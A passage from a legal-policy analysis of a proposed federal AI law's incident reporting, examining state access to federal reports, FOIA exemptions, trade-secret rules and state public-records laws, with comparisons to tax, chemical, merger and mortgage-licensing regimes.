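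At least two states, Washington and Colorado, have enacted the model law, both in 2025. California and several other states have considered it, so the total may now be higher. The law exempts the filings from public-records requests and lets an attorney general share them with other states that have adopted similar rules with equally strong confidentiality. The sharing provision gives states a practical reason to join, which California's SB 53 does not offer.

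Congress had kept the federal copies from the states, but it had never stopped the states from asking companies for copies directly. The states could therefore get around the 1985 rulings, although they took four decades to make full use of this option. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act might prevent them from doing the same for AI reports.

### Tax returns

Federal tax law offers an example of a reliable right of access. Under section 6103(d) of the Internal Revenue Code, federal returns "shall be open" to a state's tax agency for administering state tax laws. The head of the agency must request the returns in writing and name the people who will see them, who cannot include the governor. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can withhold information that would identify a confidential informant or seriously impair a tax investigation, but it has no general power to refuse.

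The states accept strict conditions in exchange. They must keep a record of requests, store the information securely, limit access to people who need it, and report to the IRS on their safeguards. The IRS inspects agencies about every three years and can stop sharing information with any that does not protect it. A state employee who willfully discloses a tax return commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Looking at one without permission can lead to a year in prison. The taxpayer can also sue for damages.

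These rules did not prevent the 2012 theft from South Carolina's Department of Revenue, but Congress kept the exchange because both the federal government and the states would lose revenue without it. A state can compare the income someone declared to the IRS with the amount on their state return, and the IRS learns from state audits. A federal AI office would have no similar reason to keep the states satisfied unless they still collected reports that it wanted to see.

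States with an income tax have access to federal returns but still require taxpayers to file a state return. Most start from the income figure on the federal return and adjust it, so the state form repeats much of the federal one. Tax software can send both returns to the IRS together, and the state then retrieves its own. Taxpayers do most of the work once, but the state still gets a separate return that answers its own questions.

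Congress went further in 1972, when it passed a law under which the IRS would collect a state's income tax free of charge if the state adopted rules close to the federal ones. No state accepted, and Congress repealed the offer in 1990. State legislators presumably did not want their tax base to change every time Congress changed the federal one. They might also object to Congress changing their definition of a critical safety incident, though they have much less at stake because incident reports don't raise revenue.

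The tax code also covers copies of federal returns that states collect directly from taxpayers. If a state requires taxpayers to attach their federal return to their state return, the IRS may not give that state any federal tax information unless state law protects the attached copy. Congress could set the same condition for AI, requiring a state to protect the reports it collected itself before it could read the federal ones.

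### Chemical submissions

Chemical companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of new substances under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In *Chemical Regulation*, the Government Accountability Office (2005) reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 percent of these notices. The EPA could not share that information with state officials, even those responsible for chemical safety.

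Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA must now disclose confidential submissions to a state, local or tribal government that asks in writing, if it needs them to administer or enforce a law. The requesting government must first sign an agreement with the EPA and show that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret and procedures for doing so that are comparable to the EPA's.

The EPA must share the documents once an agreement is in place, but the agreement gives it considerable influence over when sharing begins. A state with a broad public-records law might have to amend that law to qualify. The EPA published guidance on the process in 2018, two years after Congress created the right. It does not seem to have published how many states have signed agreements or received documents, so there is no good evidence of how well the system works. If few states have used it, that could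 be because the paperwork discourages them or because few want the information.

Some states have built their own reporting systems because federal law does not require the information they want. A federal notice about a new chemical, for example, would not list which toys or pans contain it. A 2008 Washington law requires makers of children's products to report certain hazardous chemicals, and Oregon passed a similar law in 2015. Manufacturers can report to both states through one shared database. A 2023 Minnesota law requires reports on products containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals found in some nonstick and stain-resistant goods.

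The 2016 amendments allow such laws. They preempt many state restrictions on a chemical once the EPA has acted on it, but they let states require information that no federal law already requires. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would be stricter, barring states from asking about catastrophic risk even when no federal form covers the question.

### Mortgage licensing

In mortgage licensing, state and federal officials avoided the problem of passing records between governments by sharing one system. In January 2008, state bank supervisors opened an online registry where a loan officer could file one record and use it to apply for a license in any of seven participating states. Congress made the registry national that July, after careless and dishonest lending had helped cause the financial crisis. Each state had a year to pass a suitable licensing law and join, or two years if its legislature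 met only every other year. A federal department would license loan officers in any state that failed to do so.

All fifty states joined the system, and they still decide who gets a license. State supervisors run the system, and federal regulators also use it to register loan officers who work for banks. A state's own staff can open a record without waiting for the federal government to forward it.

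Under 12 U.S.C. 5111, confidential information stays confidential after it is entered in the mortgage licensing system, and neither FOIA nor a state public-records law can force its release. State and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services can share it with one another without losing that protection, but that group would not automatically include an attorney general. Some facts, such as a loan officer's employment history and public disciplinary record, remain open to everyone.

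A shared reporting system for AI could be small. A developer would enter an incident once, and the system would alert the federal office and every participating state simultaneously. Officials could open the parts of the report that the law allowed them to see. If the states jointly owned the system, as they do the one for mortgage licensing, a new administration could not simply switch off their access. A federal agency could still argue that it should control a system holding national security information, and it would have a good case when the reports concerned stolen model weights.

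### Where states relied on a shared filing

The four systems differ from AI reporting in scale, urgency and what each government needs from the other.

| | Who files | How soon a state needs the filing | Federal duty to share | What states collect themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Companies in about 1,800 deals in fiscal 2023 | During a waiting period of about 30 days | None; states need a waiver | A copy of the federal form, in at least two states |
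| Income taxes | More than 150 million individuals and couples a year | Within months | Yes, on written request | A state return |
| Chemicals | Makers of new and existing chemicals | Usually within months | Yes, under an agreement | Product reports in some states |
| Mortgages | Hundreds of thousands of loan officers | Before granting a license | Unnecessary; states run the system | The same filing |
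| Frontier AI under the July bill | At most 15 companies, on the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for its own proposal | Within hours for some incidents | Implied, with no deadline | Little, if section 9 displaces their laws |

Mortgage licensing is the only one of the four in which states entirely replaced their own forms with a shared one. The states helped design the form, could read the completed forms directly, and kept the power to act on what they contained. Congress also threatened to take over licensing in any state that didn't join. None of these conditions exists yet for AI reporting, although a system for a few developers would be far easier to build than one for hundreds of thousands of loan officers.

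State tax agencies had the strongest legal right to federal filings but still required their own, because they needed information that the federal form did not collect, such as how much income someone earned in the state. AI incidents vary less from state to state. If a thief copies a model's weights, Ohio and Oregon need much the same facts, so a good federal report could replace state reports more easily than a federal tax return could replace a state return.

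The merger cases resemble AI most closely in their politics, since both involve a few large companies with valuable secrets and federal officials who may not want state attorneys general to challenge their decisions. When federal officials would not share merger filings, states relied on companies to provide copies voluntarily until state laws required them to. But companies report mergers before completing them, and AI incidents only after something has gone wrong, so a state could not spend months negotiating a waiver while someone was using a stolen model to attack its hospitals.

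Chemical regulation is the closest parallel to the exchange the FRONTIER Act proposes, because a single law gave states access to information submitted to the federal government and limited some of the states' powers. But the chemical law made sharing mandatory and let states keep asking for information that federal law did not require. The FRONTIER Act would take away more of the states' power to ask for information, and the Under Secretary might never send them the reports offered in return.

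## Could the public obtain the reports under federal FOIA?

Anyone can request a federal record under FOIA without giving a reason, so a newspaper could obtain reports that were never shared with a state. If the Commerce Department refuses a request, the requester can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh and can read the report in private, and the department has to prove that an exemption applies. The department must also release any part of the report that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

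FOIA has no exemption for information just because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy wanted to withhold maps showing how far an explosion at a weapons depot might reach. It relied on an exemption for agencies' personnel rules, but the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover the maps. The court suggested that the Navy could classify such records, rely on a different exemption or ask Congress for a new one.

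Commerce would have much the same choices with AI reports. Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold properly classified records. For other records, the department would rely mainly on Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects, and Exemption 4, which covers companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 is safer for a developer because the department needs to show only that the statute qualifies and that the report falls under it. Under Exemption 4, it must defend the secrecy of each piece of information.

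### The rule that new laws must cite Exemption 3

A statute qualifies under Exemption 3 if it leaves the agency no discretion to release the records, sets particular criteria for withholding them, or names particular types of records to withhold. For a long time there was "considerable uncertainty" about which statutes met this test, according to *FOIA Exemption 3's Clear Statement Rule and the Canon of Repeal*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. The OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 added a simpler condition for statutes enacted after 28 October 2009, which must specifically cite Exemption 3's paragraph, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3).

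In December 2020, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether Congress can exempt records from FOIA without citing Exemption 3. Both cases concerned a database in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) records the guns it traces for police. Since the early 2000s, Congress has barred the bureau from disclosing the data through clauses in spending laws, known as the Tiahrt riders. It re-enacted the rider two months after the OPEN FOIA Act, and again in 2012, in essentially the same words. Neither version cited Exemption 3, according to the opinion in *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms* on vLex.

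The Center for Investigative Reporting, a California news organization, asked how many traced guns had once belonged to law enforcement agencies. The Ninth Circuit ruled on 3 December 2020 that the rider did not exempt the data because the rider lacked the citation, according to Justia's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Justice* (2020). The judges sent the case back to the lower court to find out whether the database could produce the figures.

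Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, wanted statistics on guns used in suicides and attempted suicides (Pullano, *Gun Use in US Suicides Kept Secret With 2nd Circuit Ruling*, 2020). It won in 2019, when a New York judge found that the bureau had not identified a qualifying statute (Department of Justice, *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF*, 2019). The Second Circuit reversed that decision on 23 December 2020, reasoning that an earlier Congress cannot stop a later one from passing an effective law. If the "plain import or fair implication" of the rider was to exempt the data, judges had to apply the rider even without the citation (Justia, *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms*, 2020).

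The Ninth Circuit never decided whether one Congress can bind the next in this way, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The court held that the government had waived the argument, which leaves the government free to raise it in a later case. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought it wrong to make the rider conform to an earlier statute. The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in September 2021 but kept its holding on the citation. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question.

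Until it does, the answer may depend on where the requester lives. FOIA lets people sue in their home district, in the district where the agency keeps the records, or in Washington, DC. A reporter in San Francisco could file at home, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds the judge. A reporter in New York who wanted to avoid the Second Circuit's ruling could file in Washington.

### What section 5(r) would protect

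Section 5(r) of the bill before the US House of Representatives is a FOIA exemption for the work of IVOs, the licensed assessors of the largest developers. It exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary" from disclosure "under section 552 of title 5." The section cites FOIA as a whole, but the OPEN FOIA Act requires a citation to paragraph (b)(3).

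A requester in California could argue that the exemption therefore fails. The argument is weaker than it was against the gun rider, which did not cite Exemption 3 or anything near it. Section 5(r) is headed "FOIA exemption," so its purpose would be clear to anyone voting for it. The exemption would almost certainly be upheld in the Second Circuit and probably elsewhere, but a developer might wait two or three years for a court to confirm that. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding "(b)(3)" after "section 552."

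Congress has cited section 552(b)(3) before, in the 2018 export-control law and in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secrecy rule in the Defense Production Act dates from 1950, so it does not need the citation. The Commerce Department could probably use that rule to refuse a request for anything it kept from its 2024 survey of AI developers.

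Section 5(r) also has gaps that a citation would not fill. It covers materials disclosed to the Under Secretary, but the bill also lets the US Attorney General demand an unredacted assessment directly from the developer or the IVO. A requester could ask the Justice Department for that copy and argue that section 5(r) does not apply to it. The exemption could be least certain for the referral an IVO must make when it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, because that referral goes to the Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary, and because it may not count as an assessment report.

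### Reports without an exemption clause

Section 4, which requires incident reports and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, has no FOIA clause. Its need-to-know rule and its requirement to protect the reports from "unauthorized access" would not satisfy the Ninth Circuit without a citation to Exemption 3.

They might not satisfy the Second Circuit either. Commerce could argue that a report meant only for staff with a need to know is plainly not meant for the public, but a release that FOIA requires is authorized. Congress would also have written an express exemption into section 5 of the same bill and left it out of section 4. Judges usually treat such an omission as deliberate, though the drafters more likely overlooked it, since incident reports are at least as sensitive as assessments.

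The table shows how each document would probably fare under Exemption 3 alone.

| Document in federal files | FOIA clause in the July bill | If courts insist on the citation | If courts follow the Second Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVO assessment | Section 5(r) | Probably exempt, but open to challenge | Exempt |
| Developer's post-assessment report | Section 5(r), if it counts as a "summary" | Doubtful | Probably exempt |
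| IVO's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | None that clearly applies | Not exempt | Doubtful |
| Incident report | None | Not exempt | Doubtful |
| Quarterly summary of catastrophic risk | None | Not exempt | Doubtful |
| Unredacted framework or transparency report | None | Not exempt | Probably not exempt |

A requester could also ask for figures instead of documents. If the Under Secretary kept incident reports in a database, a journalist could ask how many each developer had filed. FOIA does not require an agency to create new records, but the Ninth Circuit held that searching a database for a subset of its existing data does not create one. The Second Circuit did not need to decide this question because it found that the rider protected even the totals.

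Trahan's November outline does not seem to fix the omission, since neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues mention FOIA in their accounts of it. The outline would expand incident reporting, so the federal office would hold more unprotected reports than under the July bill unless the full text exempts them from FOIA.

### Confidential commercial information

Without Exemption 3, the department would turn to Exemption 4. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered that agency to release the figures because disclosure was unlikely to cause the stores substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily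 and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

By saying "at least," the court left open whether information loses its protection when the government has not promised privacy. It did not have to decide, because the government had promised the grocers privacy. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act lets developers report incidents "confidentially," which is probably enough of a promise. Developers would have a harder time showing a promise for the ownership statements they file when they register, because the Under Secretary must publish a list of registered developers and the bill excludes only their contact details from it.

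The information must also be commercial, and it is not obvious that an account of an accident is. In a 2023 case about the companies that supply drugs for federal executions, the appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would hurt a company's business. But in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the same court had let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use Exemption 4 to withhold safety reports from the nuclear power industry. Utilities had set up an institute after the Three Mile Island accident to study mishaps at their plants, and it gave the commission its reports on condition that the commission did not publish them. An AI incident report closely resembles those reports, although the institute supplied them voluntarily.

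Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold an exempt record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. This rule does not apply to Exemption 3. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interests. To withhold a report under Exemption 4, an agency therefore has to explain how disclosure would damage the developer's business. This restores part of the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court discarded in 2019.

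### The four fields of the invented report

If Congress required the hypothetical training-run report but did not exempt it under Exemption 3, the judge would consider each of its four fields separately.

Whether the public could obtain a model's computing total depends on whether the developer customarily keeps that figure private. Meta published the total for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so it could hardly call that number confidential. A developer that has never revealed its total of, say, 3 × 10^26 operations could withhold it by explaining that a competitor would use it to estimate the model's cost. But three years later, when the model is obsolete, the department might struggle to foresee any harm from disclosure.

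If the county has published a building permit with the site's address, the address is not private and Commerce would have to release it. Commerce could withhold the site's layout, because the developer keeps it secret and sabotage would damage the developer's business.

The field describing how the developer protects its model weights is the easiest to justify withholding, because a thief could use it to steal the company's most valuable asset. The public would get only the general description that the developer has already published in its safety framework.

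Test results that appear in the developer's transparency report are already public. The prompts and methods behind them are probably confidential, and competitors could copy them. But a test showing how a model helps with a biological weapon would be withheld mainly because someone might build the weapon, and Exemption 4 does not protect public safety as such. Commerce would need to identify a commercial harm as well, or have the results classified. If the only likely harm is embarrassment because the private results look worse than the published ones, a court could well order their release.

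The reporter in this example would probably receive a page with the developer's name and the site's address, and little else that was new. The developer would also have a chance to object first, because a 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential. The company can sue to stop the release.

### Does giving a state a copy waive the exemption?

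An agency can lose an exemption by making the same information public. Under *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), this happens only if the requested information matches what the government released earlier, is equally specific, and was released officially and publicly. Sending an incident report to a state attorney general in confidence is not a public release, so the federal exemption should still apply in most cases.

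Courts have let federal agencies share documents on a limited basis and still withhold them from the public. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the appeals court in Washington held that the Army could withhold a legal memorandum even though it had given the memorandum to a member of Congress. The same court reached a similar result in *Rockwell International v. Department of Justice* (2001), where the department had shown documents to a House subcommittee on the understanding that they would stay confidential.

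A state could not rely on these rulings completely, because FOIA gives Congress special treatment that it does not give to states. In *North Dakota ex rel. Olson v. Andrus* (1978), the Eighth Circuit held that the Interior Department had waived its right to withhold documents about a disputed water project from North Dakota, because it had already let the Audubon Society, an environmental group, see them. The judges objected to the government choosing which outsiders could read its files.

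A written agreement makes it much easier to show that a state differs from other outside recipients. It could restrict access to named staff, limit use of the report to enforcing the Act, and require the state to warn the federal office before answering a subpoena or records request. If a reporter later claimed a waiver, the department could show the judge the agreement. If officials instead shared the report by phone and unmarked email, the department would have only an official's recollection of what the state had promised.

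Exemption 4 has an additional safeguard, since confidentiality depends on how the developer treats its own information. A federal official does not end that confidentiality by sending a report to Ohio. But if Ohio publishes the report, whether by mistake or because its public-records law requires it, the information is no longer confidential and the federal office cannot withhold it under Exemption 4, even if the two governments had agreed to keep it secret.

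Congress could settle most of this in the statute. Under the 2022 law on cyberattack reports, filing a report does not waive any legal protection, including trade secret protection. A clause in the FRONTIER Act could apply the same rule when the Under Secretary passes a report to a state. The July bill has no such clause, but it would let the Under Secretary write rules on sending reports to states securely, and those rules could require an agreement.

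### Why officials need express authority to share

FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not forbid it to release them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. An employee who does so faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The Act covers disclosure "in any manner or to any extent," so sending a report confidentially to a single state attorney general could count.

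Authority to share can come from a statute or from some regulations. In the Chrysler case, the Labor Department had relied on its own disclosure rules to release a carmaker's reports on its workforce. The court held that the rules did not provide that authority, because Congress had not given the department power to make such rules and the department had not sought public comment on them.

The opt-in rules under the FRONTIER Act should pass this test, because the bill specifically authorizes them and requires public notice and comment. Until the rules exist, an Under Secretary who wanted to send a state an incident report would have to rely only on the right of attorneys general to "opt in to receive" reports. That is probably sufficient authority, but the Under Secretary might prefer to wait for the rules rather than take the risk.

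The Trade Secrets Act restricts sharing most for documents that the opt-in omits, such as post-assessment reports. The Under Secretary could otherwise choose to send these to states in full, but under the Act would need separate authority to share any parts that contain protected business information. The broader access in the June draft, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described it, would have removed most of this problem.

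Congress should therefore list the documents that the Under Secretary may share and name the officials who may receive them. It should also penalize leaks by state employees, because the Trade Secrets Act is aimed at federal employees. The law on federal tax returns already penalizes such leaks.

Commerce could not use the Trade Secrets Act to make up for the missing FOIA clause in section 4. The appeals court in Washington ruled in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that the Act is too general to qualify under Exemption 3. The Act covers at least everything Exemption 4 covers, so a record outside the Act is also outside Exemption 4.

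### The case for public disclosure

An exemption for every AI report would make it hard for outsiders to check either the developers or the office that regulates them. Suppose a company reported in March that it had lost control of a model, the Under Secretary did nothing, and a similar accident injured people in September. The March report would be the best evidence that the government had been warned, but the exemption would let the government withhold it indefinitely.

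Gun-trace data gives some idea of how withholding the reports could hurt research. Giffords (2020), a gun-control organization that filed a brief in the Everytown case, argued that researchers had used the data to suggest how police could identify problem dealers and buyers. After ATF began withholding the data in 2003, national research on illegal gun markets became scarce. Giffords was supporting one side in the case, and a shortage of studies can have several causes. Still, it is hard to study a market without records of what moves through it, and it would be similarly hard to study which safeguards fail at AI companies without the reports.

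Journalists have a related interest in figures that no single document contains. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) filed a brief for data journalists and media organizations that wanted wider access to government databases. With a database of AI incidents, a reporter could find out whether thefts of model weights were becoming more common or whether one developer kept reporting late. The government could release the data needed to answer either question without describing developers' security measures.

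Section 5(r) would also remove an outside check on redactions. Ordinarily, a reporter could request the full text of an IVO assessment and have a judge decide whether each of the developer's redactions was justified. Under the bill, only officials could challenge a redaction.

Section 4(l) requires the Under Secretary to send Congress an anonymized yearly report on incidents, which answers some of these objections. The bill does not require publication, but a reporter could request the report under FOIA. The department would have few grounds for refusing, since the Under Secretary must leave out trade secrets and security details.

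The report would still be a limited substitute. It would not cover quarterly summaries or IVO assessments, or name the companies. Like California's yearly report, it might contain little more than a total. That total could usefully show a sudden rise in incidents, but not whether the office had responded to them.

Congress could make the same clause more useful by requiring the Under Secretary to publish the report, count incidents by type and state how many led to an investigation or a penalty. It could also put a time limit on the exemption for incident reports. The bill requires developers to keep the redacted parts of their published documents for at least five years, and the Under Secretary could review old incident reports for release after the same period. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model and its defenses, and any passages that are still dangerous could stay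 secret.

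## Could the public obtain the states' copies?

When the Under Secretary sends a report to a state attorney general, FOIA does not cover the state's copy, but it can be requested under that state's public-records law. The attorney general's office first decides whether to release it, and if the requester sues, a state judge decides. Some states, such as Virginia, give a right of access only to their own citizens, but most accept requests from anywhere. A reporter could send the same request to every attorney general who had opted in, and a release by any one of them would make the report public.

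Congress can prevent public access to the states' copies with a clause in a federal statute that bars states from releasing shared information under their own public-records laws. The bill before the US House of Representatives has no such clause. Section 5(r) exempts IVO assessments from FOIA but not from state public-records laws, and the need-to-know rule for incident reports applies only to the Under Secretary.

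In June, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected that the discussion draft's "data-sharing requirements" could put trade secrets at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He did not single out the states, but developers would find the states' copies the hardest to protect, because each copy would fall under a different law.

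### California, New York and Illinois

California's attorney general would have ten days to answer a request, or 24 in unusual circumstances. The state exempts records whose disclosure is "exempted or prohibited pursuant to federal or state law," but California courts read that phrase narrowly. The state's Supreme Court has held that it "merely incorporates other prohibitions established by law," and Justice McAdams repeated that line for a state appeals court in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2009). A developer might argue that section 5(r) makes an assessment "exempted," but since a FOIA exemption does not forbid release, a California judge would probably find no prohibition to incorporate.

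The developer would then have to rely on state law to keep the report confidential. California's evidence code protects trade secrets, unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause an injustice. Another exemption covers the attorney general's investigations and intelligence information, though a routine quarterly summary might fit neither category. SB 53 exempts reports that developers file with California from public disclosure, but that exemption might not cover a copy the state receives from the federal government.

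California also has a balancing test, which lets officials withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. They must prove this case by case, and the requester's motive doesn't matter. After a refusal, the requester can go straight to a state trial court.

New York has no general balancing test. It exempts records that a state or federal statute specifically exempts from disclosure. Section 5(r) is a statute, but it refers only to FOIA. The state's Committee on Open Government, which advises agencies, has said that a regulation does not count as a statute, so confidentiality rules written by the Under Secretary might not satisfy New York's exemption.

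New York exempts commercial information only if its release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company. The US Supreme Court dropped a similar test for FOIA in 2019, so a developer would need more evidence to keep information from the public under New York law than under the federal act. New York's highest court held in *Washington Post v. New York State Insurance Department* (1984) that an agency cannot make a record exempt by promising to keep it confidential.

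Two other exemptions in New York suit AI reports better. One covers records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. The other protects the computer security of state agencies and of organizations that have shared information with them. A developer that reported only to the federal office might not qualify for the second, because it would not have shared anything with New York directly. Requesters appeal denials first to an official within the agency and then to a state court.

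Illinois officials may withhold information that a federal or state statute or regulation specifically prohibits them from releasing. Section 5(r) would probably not qualify because it prohibits nothing. Commercial information is exempt only if the company supplied it under a claim of confidentiality and its release would cause competitive harm. A developer should therefore mark its federal report as confidential when filing it, even if the federal form does not ask for this.

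Illinois requires officials to prove an exemption by clear and convincing evidence. A requester can challenge a refusal in court or ask the state's Public Access Counselor to review it. The counselor works in the attorney general's office, which creates a potential conflict of interest when that office issued the refusal.

State legislators can add an exemption to public-records law specifically for AI reports. In the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, Illinois representative Kimberly Du Buclet proposed sending incident reports to the attorney general and amending the section of the state's public-records law that lists exemptions found in other statutes. The bill has not become law.

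Such amendments are harder in states whose constitutions guarantee access to public records. California's guarantee, which voters added in 2004, requires courts to read exemptions narrowly. Florida's legislature needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to create an exemption and must explain why it is necessary. Montana's constitution allows secrecy where individual privacy clearly outweighs the public's interest in disclosure, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that companies have no such privacy right. They can still protect trade secrets as property. A valid federal statute would override all three guarantees, because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state constitutions.

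### The invented report in three states

Suppose Congress required the invented training-run report and the federal office shared it with the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. The table shows which fields the public could probably obtain from the states if no federal law barred disclosure, and how such a bar would change the result.

| Field | California | New York | Illinois | With a federal bar |
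|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing total | Secret if the developer can show it is a trade secret | Secret only if release would cause substantial competitive injury | Secret if the developer claimed confidentiality and release would cause competitive harm | Secret |
| Site | Public, if a county permit already shows the address | Public, on the same condition | Public, on the same condition | Secret in the state's copy, but still public in the county's permit |
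| Layout | Probably secret under the balancing test | Probably secret for safety reasons | Doubtful | Secret |
| Protection of the weights | Secret | Secret | Probably secret, as commercial information | Secret |
| Test results | Dangerous details secret, but embarrassing findings might come out | Much the same | Secret only as far as release would harm the developer commercially | Secret |

The dangerous test results might be better protected from disclosure in California or New York than at the federal level, because FOIA's Exemption 4 protects commercial interests rather than public safety. California could withhold instructions for making a weapon under its balancing test, and New York could withhold them because releasing them could endanger lives. Illinois has an exemption for security measures against attacks on a community, but it might not cover the results of a model's capability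 tests.

The computing total would be most likely to become public in New York. A judge there might decide that letting competitors work out the model's cost would not be a substantial injury, particularly if journalists had already published a good estimate. Once New York released the figure, the other two states would have little reason to keep it secret.

A federal bar would remove these differences for the states' copies of the report. It would not cover a building permit that a county issued, because the permit did not come from the federal government.

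### Existing federal bars

Congress has barred states from disclosing several kinds of sensitive information. A presidential commission set up in 1996 found that the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems were reluctant to share confidential business information with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. In 2002 Congress responded with what is now section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024). Under that section, if a company voluntarily submits critical infrastructure information and a federal agency shares it with a state, the state may not release it under a public-records law, and it needs the company's written consent to pass it to anyone else.

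The five main bars differ in what they cover and in how far they limit a state's use of the information.

| Federal law | Information covered | Rule for a state's copy | Use in a state enforcement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure information, 6 U.S.C. 673 | Information that a company volunteers and asks the government to protect | No release under state records laws | No direct use in a civil case without the company's consent, if it submitted the information in good faith |
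| Homeland security information, 6 U.S.C. 482 | Information about terrorism that federal agencies share with states | Stays under federal control; state disclosure laws do not apply | No specific ban |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, 6 U.S.C. 1503 and 1504 | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defenses against them | Exempt from state records laws | No use in enforcement against lawful activity |
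| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), 6 U.S.C. 681e | Companies' reports of cyberattacks and ransom payments to CISA | Exempt from state records laws | The report cannot be evidence |
| Chemical-accident scenarios, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(7)(H) | Estimates of how a chemical release would affect the surrounding area | State employees may not disclose it to the public, except as the law allows | No specific ban |

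None of these provisions would reliably protect reports filed under the FRONTIER Act. Section 673 covers only voluntary submissions, and the FRONTIER Act would make most reports compulsory. The homeland security provision might cover a terrorist group's theft of model weights, but not a developer's loss of control over its own model. The 2015 Act would protect technical details such as the address of the computer the thieves used, but probably not an account of why the company's guards failed to notice them.

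CIRCIA comes closest in subject, because a theft of model weights may also be a cyberattack. It protects both compulsory and voluntary reports that companies submit to CISA, so it would not cover a separate report to the Commerce Department. Another section of the U.S. Code requires other federal agencies that receive reports of cyberattacks to give them to CISA within 24 hours. The Commerce Department might therefore have to forward an AI incident report to CISA within that time, but the FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for sending it to a state.

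CIRCIA's reporting duties and the 24-hour rule begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, but there is no confirmation that a final version is in force.

The 2015 Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December, when its latest extension ends (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress renewed it retroactively the following February (law firm Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The House has passed a defense bill that would renew the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Republican Rand Paul has insisted on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

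If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but anything they share later could go unprotected unless Congress again renews the law retroactively. Congress should not put an expiry date on a bar on disclosing AI reports, because a developer deciding how much to write about a weakness needs to know that the protection will last as long as the weakness does.

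The chemical law is unusual because it lets the public see some of what it protects. Congress passed it in 1999, when the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to release chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios and federal investigators warned that terrorists could use them. People can still read paper copies in federal reading rooms but can't photocopy or remove them. State employees who willfully disclose the scenarios outside the permitted channels face fines. The law also lets states publish similar data they collect under their own laws.

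A clause for AI reports could combine parts of these laws. CIRCIA's clause cites FOIA's section 552(b)(3) and lists the kinds of state records laws it overrides, so similar wording would exempt AI reports from disclosure under both federal and state records laws. Congress should extend the clause to summaries and notes that state officials make from a report. Otherwise a requester who was denied the report might obtain a memo that repeats most of it.

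### County maps, oil trains and jail lists

Three disputes show how these rules work. In the first, Santa Clara County, California, had built a digital map of its land parcels that was accurate to within a foot in developed areas. The county charged for copies and made recipients sign nondisclosure agreements. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, requested the map. At the county's prices, the countywide parcel data alone would have cost about $250,000.

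The county refused, arguing in court that the federal Department of Homeland Security had accepted the map as protected critical infrastructure information. McAdams and his colleagues ruled in 2009 that the federal bar did not apply, because the statute restricts information "provided to a State or local government" and the county had provided the map to the federal government rather than receiving it. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether the federal statute overrides California's records law.

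The county also lost under California's balancing test. The county argued terrorists could use the map to find weak points in the pipelines from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir. An expert for the coalition replied that the map showed only the strips of land around the pipes, that this information was available elsewhere, and that the county could easily leave it out. A state that wanted to withhold an AI report for security reasons would likewise have to explain which details were dangerous and why it could not remove them.

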